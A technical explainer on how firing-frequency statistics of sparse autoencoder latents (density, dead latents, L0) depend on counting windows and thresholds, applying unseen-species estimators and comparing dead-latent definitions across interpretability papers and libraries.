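# Measurement artifacts in feature frequency statistics for sparse autoencoders and other learned dictionaries

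## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its firing statistics record

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They judge a dictionary partly by how often each of its units switches on as text runs through the model, how many units never do, and how these rates are distributed. These statistics depend on the dictionary, but also on which text the researchers ran, how much of it they ran, and what they counted as "on".

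### From activation vector to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called the activation vector. The individual entries, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. In the Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

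An SAE tries to undo this. It approximates the activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction of length one, and $b$ is a constant offset. The coefficient $f_i(x)$, which is zero or positive, gives the amount of direction $i$ in $x$. The number of directions $M$ is usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on vectors with 512 entries. Many combinations of directions could therefore reproduce the same $x$. Sparsity narrows the choice by requiring nearly all coefficients to be zero on any given token.

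The coefficients come from the SAE's hidden layer, whose units are the latents. Many papers call them features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, keep "feature" for the human concept that a latent may or may not capture, which avoids a good deal of confusion. The encoder computes the latents and the decoder turns them back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b$$

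The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per latent. The dot product of that row with $x-b$ is large when the two point the same way, the latent's entry in $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

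The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code. Without the rule that each $d_i$ has length one, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the directions to compensate.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an encoder view of a latent, which concerns the inputs that activate it, from a decoder view, which concerns the geometry of its direction. Firing statistics belong entirely to the encoder view. They record whether $f_i(x)$ passed a cut-off but not by how much, and they carry no information about $d_i$. A latent's encoder and decoder weights can point in quite different directions. Neel Nanda's replication, published as a comment on the 2023 paper, found a median cosine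 similarity of only 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### What makes a latent active

Later designs change the function that turns the encoder's raw outputs, the pre-activations, into latent values. Plain ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation, however weak. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, introduced TopK to language-model SAEs.

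Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax that rule. BatchTopK pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest values, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pooling. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, propose JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned positive threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

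The meaning of "active" depends on which of these functions is used. With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires does not depend on the other latents' pre-activations. Under TopK it does, and as He and colleagues point out, a latent can stay at zero merely because others are stronger on that token. The same pre-activation may therefore count as firing in one sentence but not in the next.

### The statistics, read off one small table

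Suppose a researcher runs $N$ tokens through the model and the SAE. $N$ is the counting window. A latent is active on a token when its value exceeds the activation threshold $t$, which is usually zero. If latent $i$ is active on $c_i$ of the tokens, its measured density is $c_i/N$. Its density $p_i$ is the true fraction of tokens on which it is active, over the whole distribution of text that the sample represents. Papers generally report the measured density as the density. The smallest nonzero measured density is $1/N$, the resolution limit.

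A dead latent has no recorded activity in a stated counting window. Gao and colleagues use a window of ten million tokens, and other groups use other windows. The alive fraction is the share of latents active at least once. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 10%, as many others do. L0 is the average number of active latents on an input, as defined in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

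The table below gives invented values for an SAE with four latents on a ten-token sentence. Each word counts as one token, and the threshold is zero.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| harbour | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| at | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Haifa | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 2 |
| lies | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| north | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
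| of | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| old | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| town | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Active tokens** | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| **Measured density** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | sum 1.2 |

Latents A and B are dense. C's measured density equals the resolution limit of 0.1, so we can't tell from the table whether its true density is 0.1 or 0.001. D is dead in this window, so the alive fraction is three quarters. L0 is the average of the last column, which is twelve active entries divided by ten tokens, or 1.2.

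The four measured densities also add up to 1.2, and they must. Both figures count the same twelve entries and divide by ten; L0 counts them row by row, the densities column by column. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, write L0 as the expected value of a sum of indicators, each equal to 1 when its latent exceeds a small cut-off and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of an indicator is a probability, so

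$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x) > t\}\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P\big(f_i(x) > t\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

The latents' firing frequencies sum to the average number of active latents even when the latents are correlated. In a toy model by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five features each fire with probability 0.4, and one is correlated with all the others, but the average number active is still 5 × 0.4 = 2. For measured values, the sum and the average are exactly equal as long as both are computed on the same tokens with the same threshold.

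That makes it useful for checking published numbers. A larger toy model in the same paper has 50 features whose firing probabilities fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05. These probabilities sum to about 9.9, but the paper gives the true L0 as 11, so either a stated figure is imprecise or the procedure that correlates the features changes their firing rates.

Mean density is L0 divided by the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ and 4,096 latents, finds an average activation fraction of 32/4096 ≈ 0.0078, and takes the match as confirmation that the sparsity constraint works. The match does confirm that the code keeps 32 values per token, but it doesn't show how evenly the latents fire. The average would be the same if 32 latents were active on every token and the other 4,064 were dead. The paper's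 separate finding of no dead latents, under a criterion of one million tokens, rules out that extreme.

Dense latents also contribute far more to the sum than rare ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Even so, 65 such latents at a density of 20% would contribute 13 to L0. A hundred thousand latents that each fire once in a million tokens would contribute 0.1 in total, and all of them could die without a visible change in L0. Studying rare concepts therefore requires looking at the individual densities.

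### Why researchers report them

Bricken and colleagues counted firings partly because they could not find a satisfactory equivalent of the test loss, which most machine learning researchers use to judge whether a method is improving. They considered the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with an L0 in the hundreds could score better than much sparser ones. They ended up using manual inspection, reconstruction loss, toy models with known answers, and density. They called the number of live features and the share of tokens on which they fire an "extremely useful guide".

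Bricken and colleagues hypothesized that if a language model contains concepts of widely varying frequency, the rare ones should be harder for an SAE to learn because they appear less often in its training data. A better SAE should then recover rarer concepts. So they plotted all the densities on a logarithmic scale and checked how many features the SAE had recovered and how low the density of the rarest recovered feature was. They describe the evidence that these two measures track quality as anecdotal. Deciding which features counted as recovered took some judgement, because some of their histograms had two peaks and almost nothing in the lower-density peak was interpretable. They also cautioned that much about the distribution remained unexplained, so it did not give "a clear signal of progress".

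When Gao and colleagues took no measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of latents died, which worsened reconstruction and wasted computation. Dense latents attract suspicion because a unit that fires on a third of all tokens seems unlikely to represent anything specific. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did find that very frequent latents tend to be less interpretable.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The activations themselves seem to contain signals that are present much of the time, so the number of dense latents is a poor measure of an SAE's defects.

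L0 is also hard to use as a measure of quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that when L0 is too low, comparing SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction can favor one with the wrong features. In their 50-feature toy model, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73 by blending correlated features into its latents, while an SAE built from the correct features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

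Firing statistics are still standard. He and colleagues list firing frequency among the canonical metrics for SAEs, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports three separate figures: L0 per input, the share of inputs that activate no latent, and the share of latents inactive over the preceding ten million token occurrences, which stayed under 0.025%. Separate figures are useful because L0 alone is not enough to identify inputs that activate nothing, like "north" in the table above, or latents that never fire, like D.

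### The choices behind each number

The same table gives different statistics under different counting rules. The first choice is how many tokens to count. If the researcher had stopped after "The harbour at", the SAE would be the same, but A would have a measured density of 1, C would count as dead along with D, and the alive fraction would drop from three quarters to one half.

Firing statistics also depend on what counts as active. Bussmann and colleagues count any value above zero, while Chaudhry and colleagues require the value to exceed a small constant. In the table, a threshold of 0.25 removes A's activity on "town" and B's on "old", which lowers L0 from 1.2 to 1.0.

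The choice of text matters most for specialised latents. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. On a corpus without Arabic, the latent's density would fall to roughly a fifth of its original value, assuming it still fired on other text at the same rate. The text used to measure density can also differ from the training text. Sun and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs on the web corpus OpenWebText and measured densities on another, C4.

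Density histograms normally use a logarithmic axis, and zero has no logarithm, so latent D, with a density of zero, has no place on the plot. The researcher can leave it out, so that the histogram describes only the latents that fired, or replace its zero with a tiny positive number, which puts a bar at a density that nobody measured.

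## How many tokens it takes to measure a rare latent

A latent with a count of zero may be unable to fire, or it may fire so rarely that the researcher stopped counting too soon. We can calculate how often the second case occurs by treating each token as an independent trial on which the latent fires with probability $p$. Real tokens carry less information than independent trials because neighbours in a document tend to share a topic, so the windows derived below are best treated as minimums.

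### The chance of a zero count

On one token, a latent of density $p$ stays inactive with probability $1-p$. On $N$ independent tokens it stays inactive throughout with probability

$$P(\text{no firing in } N \text{ tokens}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The exponential form works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) shows that this approximation exceeds the exact value by at most $2p$, which is negligible for rare latents. The chance of a zero count depends only on $pN$, the expected number of firings. A latent that fires once per million tokens has a 37% chance of a zero count over a million tokens, as does a latent a hundred times rarer over a hundred million.

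Even when the latent does fire, the measured density can be far off. The number of firings has variance $Np(1-p)$, so the measured density has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Relative to $p$ itself, this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

Getting the relative error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 expected firings, and getting it down to 1% takes 10,000. Each cell below gives the chance of a zero count, followed by the relative error of the measured density.

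| Density $p$ | $N = 10^5$ | $N = 10^6$ | $N = 10^7$ | $N = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.005%, ±32% | ≈ 0, ±10% | ≈ 0, ±3% | ≈ 0, ±1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 37%, ±100% | 0.005%, ±32% | ≈ 0, ±10% | ≈ 0, ±3% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 90%, – | 37%, ±100% | 0.005%, ±32% | ≈ 0, ±10% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 99%, – | 90%, – | 37%, ±100% | 0.005%, ±32% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99.9%, – | 99%, – | 90%, – | 37%, ±100% |

The dashes mark cells with fewer than one expected firing, where no measurement can be close to the true density. For example, a latent with density $10^{-7}$ counted over a million tokens has a measured density of either zero or at least $10^{-6}$, ten times the true value.

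Detecting a latent takes far fewer tokens than measuring its density. If a latent fires once in a sample of ten million tokens, its measured density is $10^{-7}$, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true density runs from about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, a factor of 220. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) suggests running an SAE over 100 million tokens to estimate its densities. That gives an error of 10% for a latent that fires once per million tokens, but it would miss more than a third of latents with a density of $10^{-8}$.

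Rare latents can be among the most interpretable in a dictionary. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs) that was active on 159 of 500,000 samples. Its interpretability score was 0.97 out of 1, one of the highest in that SAE. With 159 firings, the relative error of its measured density is about 8%. With only 1,000 samples, the latent would have had a 73% chance of never firing and therefore looking dead.

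### What a zero count rules out

A zero count still puts a limit on the density. To find the limit at 95% confidence, look for the density at which a zero count would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a latent with no firings in ten million tokens probably has a density below $3 \times 10^{-7}$. It could still fire up to about 300 times per billion tokens, so calling it "dead" overstates what the researcher has observed.

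The rule applies to one latent chosen in advance, so it can fail for some latents in a large dictionary. If 100,000 latents all had a density of exactly $3/N$, about 5,000 of them would show a zero count. A limit that holds for every latent with a zero count has to be higher. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them gives a limit of $\ln(131{,}072/0.05)/N$, or about $15/N$. With 95% confidence, every latent with a zero count has a density below that limit.

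Reading a zero count as a density of zero is an old mistake. The usual estimate of a species' frequency is its count divided by the sample size. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, warned that this estimate is poor for any species with a small count. Gale and Sampson (1995) described a large drawback of the same estimate, which is that it assigns a frequency of zero to every species missing from the sample.

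### From one latent to a whole dictionary

Adding up the chances gives the expected number of latents that look dead:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{zero counts}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_i)^N \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-p_i N}$$

As with L0, the sum holds even when latents fire together. Its terms drop quickly as $p$ rises past $1/N$. A latent with a tenth of that density has a 90% chance of a zero count, and one with ten times that density has a 0.005% chance. The share of latents that appear dead is therefore roughly the share whose density is below the resolution limit.

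A model dictionary can illustrate how much the window matters. In this model, $\log_{10} p$ follows a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. The normal shape is based on Gao and colleagues, who counted activity over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of latent density was approximately Gaussian. The mean and standard deviation are illustrative round numbers. Every latent in the model has a positive density, so none is truly dead.

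The table below divides the normal curve into steps of half a unit. The second column gives the share of latents at each step. The other columns give that share multiplied by $e^{-pN}$, which is the percentage of the whole dictionary that has that density and a zero count. For example, 12.1% of latents have a density near $10^{-6}$, and 37% of those never fire over a million tokens, which is 4.5% of the dictionary.

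| $\log_{10} p$ | Share of latents (%) | $N = 10^5$ | $N = 10^6$ | $N = 10^7$ | $N = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and higher | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −4.5 | 17.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −5 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −5.5 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −6 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −6.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| −7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
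| −7.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| −8 and lower | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| **Apparent dead share** | | **42%** | **13%** | **2%** | **0.2%** |

The same dictionary would look badly broken over 100,000 tokens and nearly perfect over 100 million.

Dictionary size has a similar effect. In this model the mean density is about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, so 100,000 latents give an L0 of 14. A dictionary of a million latents with the same L0 must have a mean density ten times lower. If the spread stays the same, every latent's expected count falls tenfold, just as it would with a tenth as many tokens. The larger dictionary then needs ten million tokens to reach the 13% that the smaller one reaches at one million. Gao and colleagues found that the most common density falls as the number of latents grows at a fixed L0.

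The percentages also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, mostly at its rare end. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the apparent dead share at $10^5$ tokens falls only from 42% to 39%, but at $10^6$ tokens it falls from 13% to 3%. Ayonrinde fitted a Zipf law, in which a latent's density is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, to SAEs released by Gao and colleagues, and the overall fit was close ($R^2$ = 0.982). If a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 32 followed the fitted curve exactly, it would have no latent rarer than about $10^{-4}$, and a sample of 100,000 tokens would be expected to miss fewer than one of them. But the fit fails beyond about rank 20,000, among the rarest latents, which Ayonrinde describes as underutilised. A curve that fits most of a dictionary can therefore still give a poor estimate of how many latents will look dead.

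Synthetic benchmarks can leave out very rare features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 known features with base firing probabilities of at least $5 \times 10^{-4}$. A latent that tracked the rarest of these would have less than a 1% chance of never firing in 10,000 samples. A dead latent in that benchmark is therefore very likely a real training failure, but the benchmark cannot test how well researchers distinguish rare latents from dead ones.

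Some latents truly never fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical SAEs on two models and finds almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to geometry visible before training starts. When the activation vectors share a large offset, latents whose encoder directions point away from it either have a negative pre-activation on every input or never rank in the top $k$. Latents that don't fire receive no ordinary gradient, so many stay dead.

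If a fraction $\pi_0$ of the dictionary is truly dead, the apparent dead share is $\pi_0$ plus the fraction that is live but never fires in the window, so it levels off at $\pi_0$ as the window grows. Making 10% of the model dictionary truly dead changes the four shares to 48%, 22%, 12% and 10%. A researcher who measures only at a million tokens would report more than twice the true share. Reporting the share at several window sizes would show whether it is still falling.

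### The problem of unseen species

Ecologists faced the same question in the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many species he had not yet caught would turn up in another two years. Orlitsky and colleagues recount the solution that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …) and predicts 75 new species.

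In an SAE, each latent corresponds to a species and each token to a day of trapping. Let $n_x$ be the number of latents active on exactly $x$ tokens. Corbet did not know how many species existed, but an SAE's width is fixed, so we know $n_0$. We don't know how many of those $n_0$ latents are rare rather than dead.

Good's estimate, which he credits to Alan Turing, uses the latents seen once. Under independent trials, a latent fires exactly once in $N$ tokens with probability $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$. Summing over latents and dividing by $N$ gives

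$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(n_1)}{N} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected total density of the latents that have not fired in $N-1$ tokens, so $n_1/N$ estimates how much the apparently dead latents contribute to L0. The identity is exact. *Forking* (2026), which studies overfitting in language models, derives the same relation for the words that can follow a given context.

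In a window of a million tokens, the model dictionary with 100,000 latents has, on average, 13,490 latents with a zero count, 8,580 that fire once, 6,130 that fire twice and 4,730 that fire three times. Turing's estimate of the total density of the unseen latents is 8,580 divided by a million, or about 0.0086. These latents make up more than an eighth of the dictionary but account for only 0.06% of an L0 of 14. Dividing 0.0086 by 13,490 gives them an average density of $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas the simple ratio would give zero. If some of them are truly dead, the rest must be denser than this average.

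Good also corrects the estimate for latents that have fired. If a latent has fired $r$ times, the formula replaces $r$ with

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

In the model, a latent seen once gets a corrected count of 2 × 6,130 / 8,580, or 1.43. The correction is upward because latents with densities somewhat above $10^{-6}$ outnumber those below it, and some of them fired only once by chance. For vocabulary, the correction is downward. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) reports that Shakespeare used 14,376 words once and 4,343 twice, so a word seen once gets a corrected count of 0.60. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the distribution, so no fixed correction would suit every dictionary.

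### Predicting a longer count

Efron and Thisted asked how many new words would turn up if somebody discovered more of Shakespeare's work. For latents, the equivalent is to extend a window of $N$ tokens by another $tN$. A latent with expected count $\lambda = pN$ is unseen so far and then appears with probability

$$e^{-\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big) = e^{-\lambda}\Big(\lambda t - \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!} + \frac{(\lambda t)^3}{3!} - \dots\Big)$$

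But $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$ is the probability that the latent has fired exactly $x$ times so far. Summed over all latents, it becomes the expected value of $n_x$, and the unknown densities drop out. What remains is the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new latents:

$$\hat{\Delta}(t) = n_1 t - n_2 t^2 + n_3 t^3 - \dots$$

For a short extension, the first two or three terms are enough. Adding 10% to the model's one million tokens gives an estimate of 858 − 61 + 5, or about 800 latents that stop looking dead. Doubling the window requires the whole series, because the powers of $t$ no longer shrink the later terms. The series then has an expected value of 5,090, which would cut the number of zero counts from 13,490 to 8,400.

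Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different. Efron and Thisted estimated that an equal amount of new text would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard deviation of 178. This standard deviation is the square root of the number of different words already seen, and it assumes that words occur independently. The same rule gives a standard deviation of 294 for the estimate of 5,090 new latents in the model dictionary.

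Beyond a doubled window, the series breaks down. The powers of $t$ grow while the signs alternate, and the sum swings wildly. Efron and Thisted calmed it with Euler's transformation, which averages the partial sums over many cut-off points. For ten times as much new text, they got 45,188 new words with a standard deviation of 3,994 when they used nine terms. With nineteen terms, the standard deviation rose to 702,566. They also computed the range of answers compatible with Shakespeare's counts, allowing each expected count to differ from its fitted value by about one standard deviation:

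| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Lowest compatible number of new words | Highest compatible number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | no limit |

The lower limit hardly changes beyond a factor of ten, because the data hold little information about words that are rarer still. The same problem applies to SAEs. Ten thousand latents with a density of $10^{-10}$ would produce about one firing in total over a million tokens, and we couldn't distinguish them from dead latents using the counts. For an SAE, though, the upper limit is finite, since at most $n_0$ new latents can appear.

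Orlitsky and colleagues later extended the range somewhat by averaging the series over random cut-offs. They prove that such estimators can work up to a $t$ proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The natural logarithm of ten million is about 16, so a window of ten million tokens cannot support a general forecast for ten billion, which is a thousand times as many.

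Most of this theory assumes that each observation shows one species, but a token activates several latents at once. Orlitsky and colleagues cover that case with a model in which each trap can catch several species, each independently of the others. The expected number of species per trap corresponds to L0. But latents do not fire independently. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) allows any dependence within an observation as long as it contains at most $B$ species, which fits a TopK SAE with $B = k$. The Good–Toulmin estimate stays close to the best possible up to a doubled window, but the guaranteed error is larger. For the model dictionary with $k = 14$, the root-mean-square error of the 5,090 estimate is at most about 1,530 under Eriksson's bound, compared with 294 calculated under independence. Computing reliable error bars from the data in this setting is still an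 open problem.

For much longer windows, Eriksson assumes a power law in which the number of species with probability above $p$ grows as a fixed power of $1/p$. The growth exponent is then $n_1$ divided by the number of species seen. Applied to the model dictionary, this rule predicts about 50,000 new latents when the window grows from one million to 100 million tokens, although only 13,490 are left to find. The prediction is too high because a power law implies an unlimited number of ever rarer species, while a dictionary of fixed width has a finite number of latents.

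Nobody seems to have published work applying these estimators to SAE latents, at least among machine learning preprints. They do appear in related work on language models. For example, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much its sampling has yet to find. Applying the estimators to an SAE would require only the firing counts that researchers already collect. They would also be easy to test by predicting the second half of a window from the first, provided both halves came from the same kind of text. Efron and Thisted set the same condition for their Shakespeare forecast, which they say would fail if the newly discovered works were all business letters.

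## How dead latents are counted during and after training

Published counts of dead latents use windows ranging from 100,000 to about 100 million tokens. Every latent in the earlier model dictionary can fire, but 42% would be counted as dead over the shortest window and 0.2% over the longest. Papers often give the window in training steps, which hides differences of this size because one step may cover a few thousand tokens or more than a hundred thousand.

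### The definitions in use

Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, so their window of ten million tokens spans about 76 steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents separate the meanings of words such as "space". They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate in 1,000 training steps, and credited that definition to Gao and colleagues. If the batch size of 8,192 in *Rethinking Evaluation* is measured in tokens, 1,000 steps cover 8.2 million tokens, close to the ten-million-token window. With batches of 131,072 tokens, 1,000 steps would cover 131 million.

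Chaudhry and colleagues record each latent's largest absolute activation over 10,000 training steps and call the latent dead if that maximum is at or below a small constant ε. They describe this window as ten to fifty million tokens. Their own batch sizes give 41 million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, 82 million for Pythia 70M, and 2.6 million samples for their synthetic data.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou, compares SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models. It counts dead latents over one window during training and a shorter one afterwards. Default windows also vary between software libraries. In releases from 2024 and 2025, the TopK trainer in the open-source library dictionary_learning uses ten million tokens, while the training library SAELens uses 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens.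 SAEBench reports the alive fraction over as many batches as the user chooses to run.

| Source | A latent is dead if it has | Window in tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | not fired in 12,500 steps | about 102 million | choosing latents to resample |
| Gao and colleagues | not fired in 10 million tokens | 10 million | AuxK flag, reported share |
| Minegishi and colleagues | not fired in 10 million tokens | 10 million | flag for the auxiliary loss |
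| Minegishi and colleagues | not fired in 1,000 steps | about 8.2 million | plot of dead latents during training |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | a largest activation of at most ε over 10,000 steps | 41 or 82 million | tracking death and recovery |
| Simon, Adams and Zou | not fired in 256,000 examples | 256,000 | AuxK flag |
| Simon, Adams and Zou | not fired on 100,000 held-out examples | 100,000 | reported share |
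| He and colleagues | not fired in 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | reported share |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (SynthSAEBench) | never fired in the evaluation set | the evaluation set | reported count |
| dictionary_learning (TopK) | not fired in 10 million tokens | 10 million | AuxK flag |
| SAELens | not fired in 1,000 steps | about 4.1 million | monitoring, auxiliary loss |
| SAEBench | never fired in the evaluation run | set by the user | reported alive fraction |

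A short window can be enough to count dead latents if the latents fire often. Simon, Adams and Zou mostly trained SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active per input, which gives a mean density of 0.8%. They found that the share of latents counted as dead stopped falling by about 100,000 examples. With 131,072 latents and the same L0, the mean density would be sixteen times lower, so their result does not show that the same window would be long enough.

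A long window helps less if the text repeats. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained on a collection of short example sentences, and 200,000 steps of 8,192 tokens come to 1.6 billion tokens, so the same sentences must have been repeated many times. A sentence that did not activate a latent the first time will not activate it later unless the SAE's weights have changed.

### The counter inside a training run

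Training code typically keeps a counter for each latent of the tokens since it last fired. After each batch, the code resets the counters of the latents that fired in that batch and adds the batch size to the others. It flags a latent as dead while its counter exceeds the window $W$. No counter can exceed $W$ before the run has processed $W$ tokens, so the dead count always starts at zero.

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at four points in training. Each time, they took the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, selected inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, and reset each dead latent's encoder and decoder weights to point toward one of those inputs. This lets the latent learn again but erases whatever it had learned before.

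A longer window makes resampling less likely to destroy a working latent, but it leaves truly dead latents idle for longer. At each check, a live latent of density $p$ has a probability of about $e^{-pW}$ of not having fired in a window of $W$ tokens. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines four times, using their ten-million-token definition of a dead latent. With those settings, a latent that fires once per ten million tokens has a 37% chance of losing its weights at each check and an 84% chance of losing them at least once. With the 102-million-token window of Bricken and colleagues, the chance at each check is about 0.004%.

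AuxK is gentler because it leaves the weights in place and adds a term to the loss. The main SAE leaves a reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on each token. AuxK takes the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, uses them to form a prediction $\hat{e}$ of that error, and adds the remaining mismatch to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

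Gao and colleagues typically set $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ to 512 and $\alpha$ to 1/32, and the extra term increased compute by about 10%. Its gradient pushes flagged latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With this term and an encoder initialized to the transpose of the decoder, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

Live latents are sometimes flagged as dead too. That SAE trained on 40 billion tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens has about 40,000 gaps between firings. Each gap exceeds ten million tokens with probability $e^{-10}$, so the latent should be flagged about twice, for roughly a million tokens, or eight steps, each time. A latent that fires a tenth as often would be flagged 37% of the time, and AuxK would repeatedly pull it towards the current reconstruction error.

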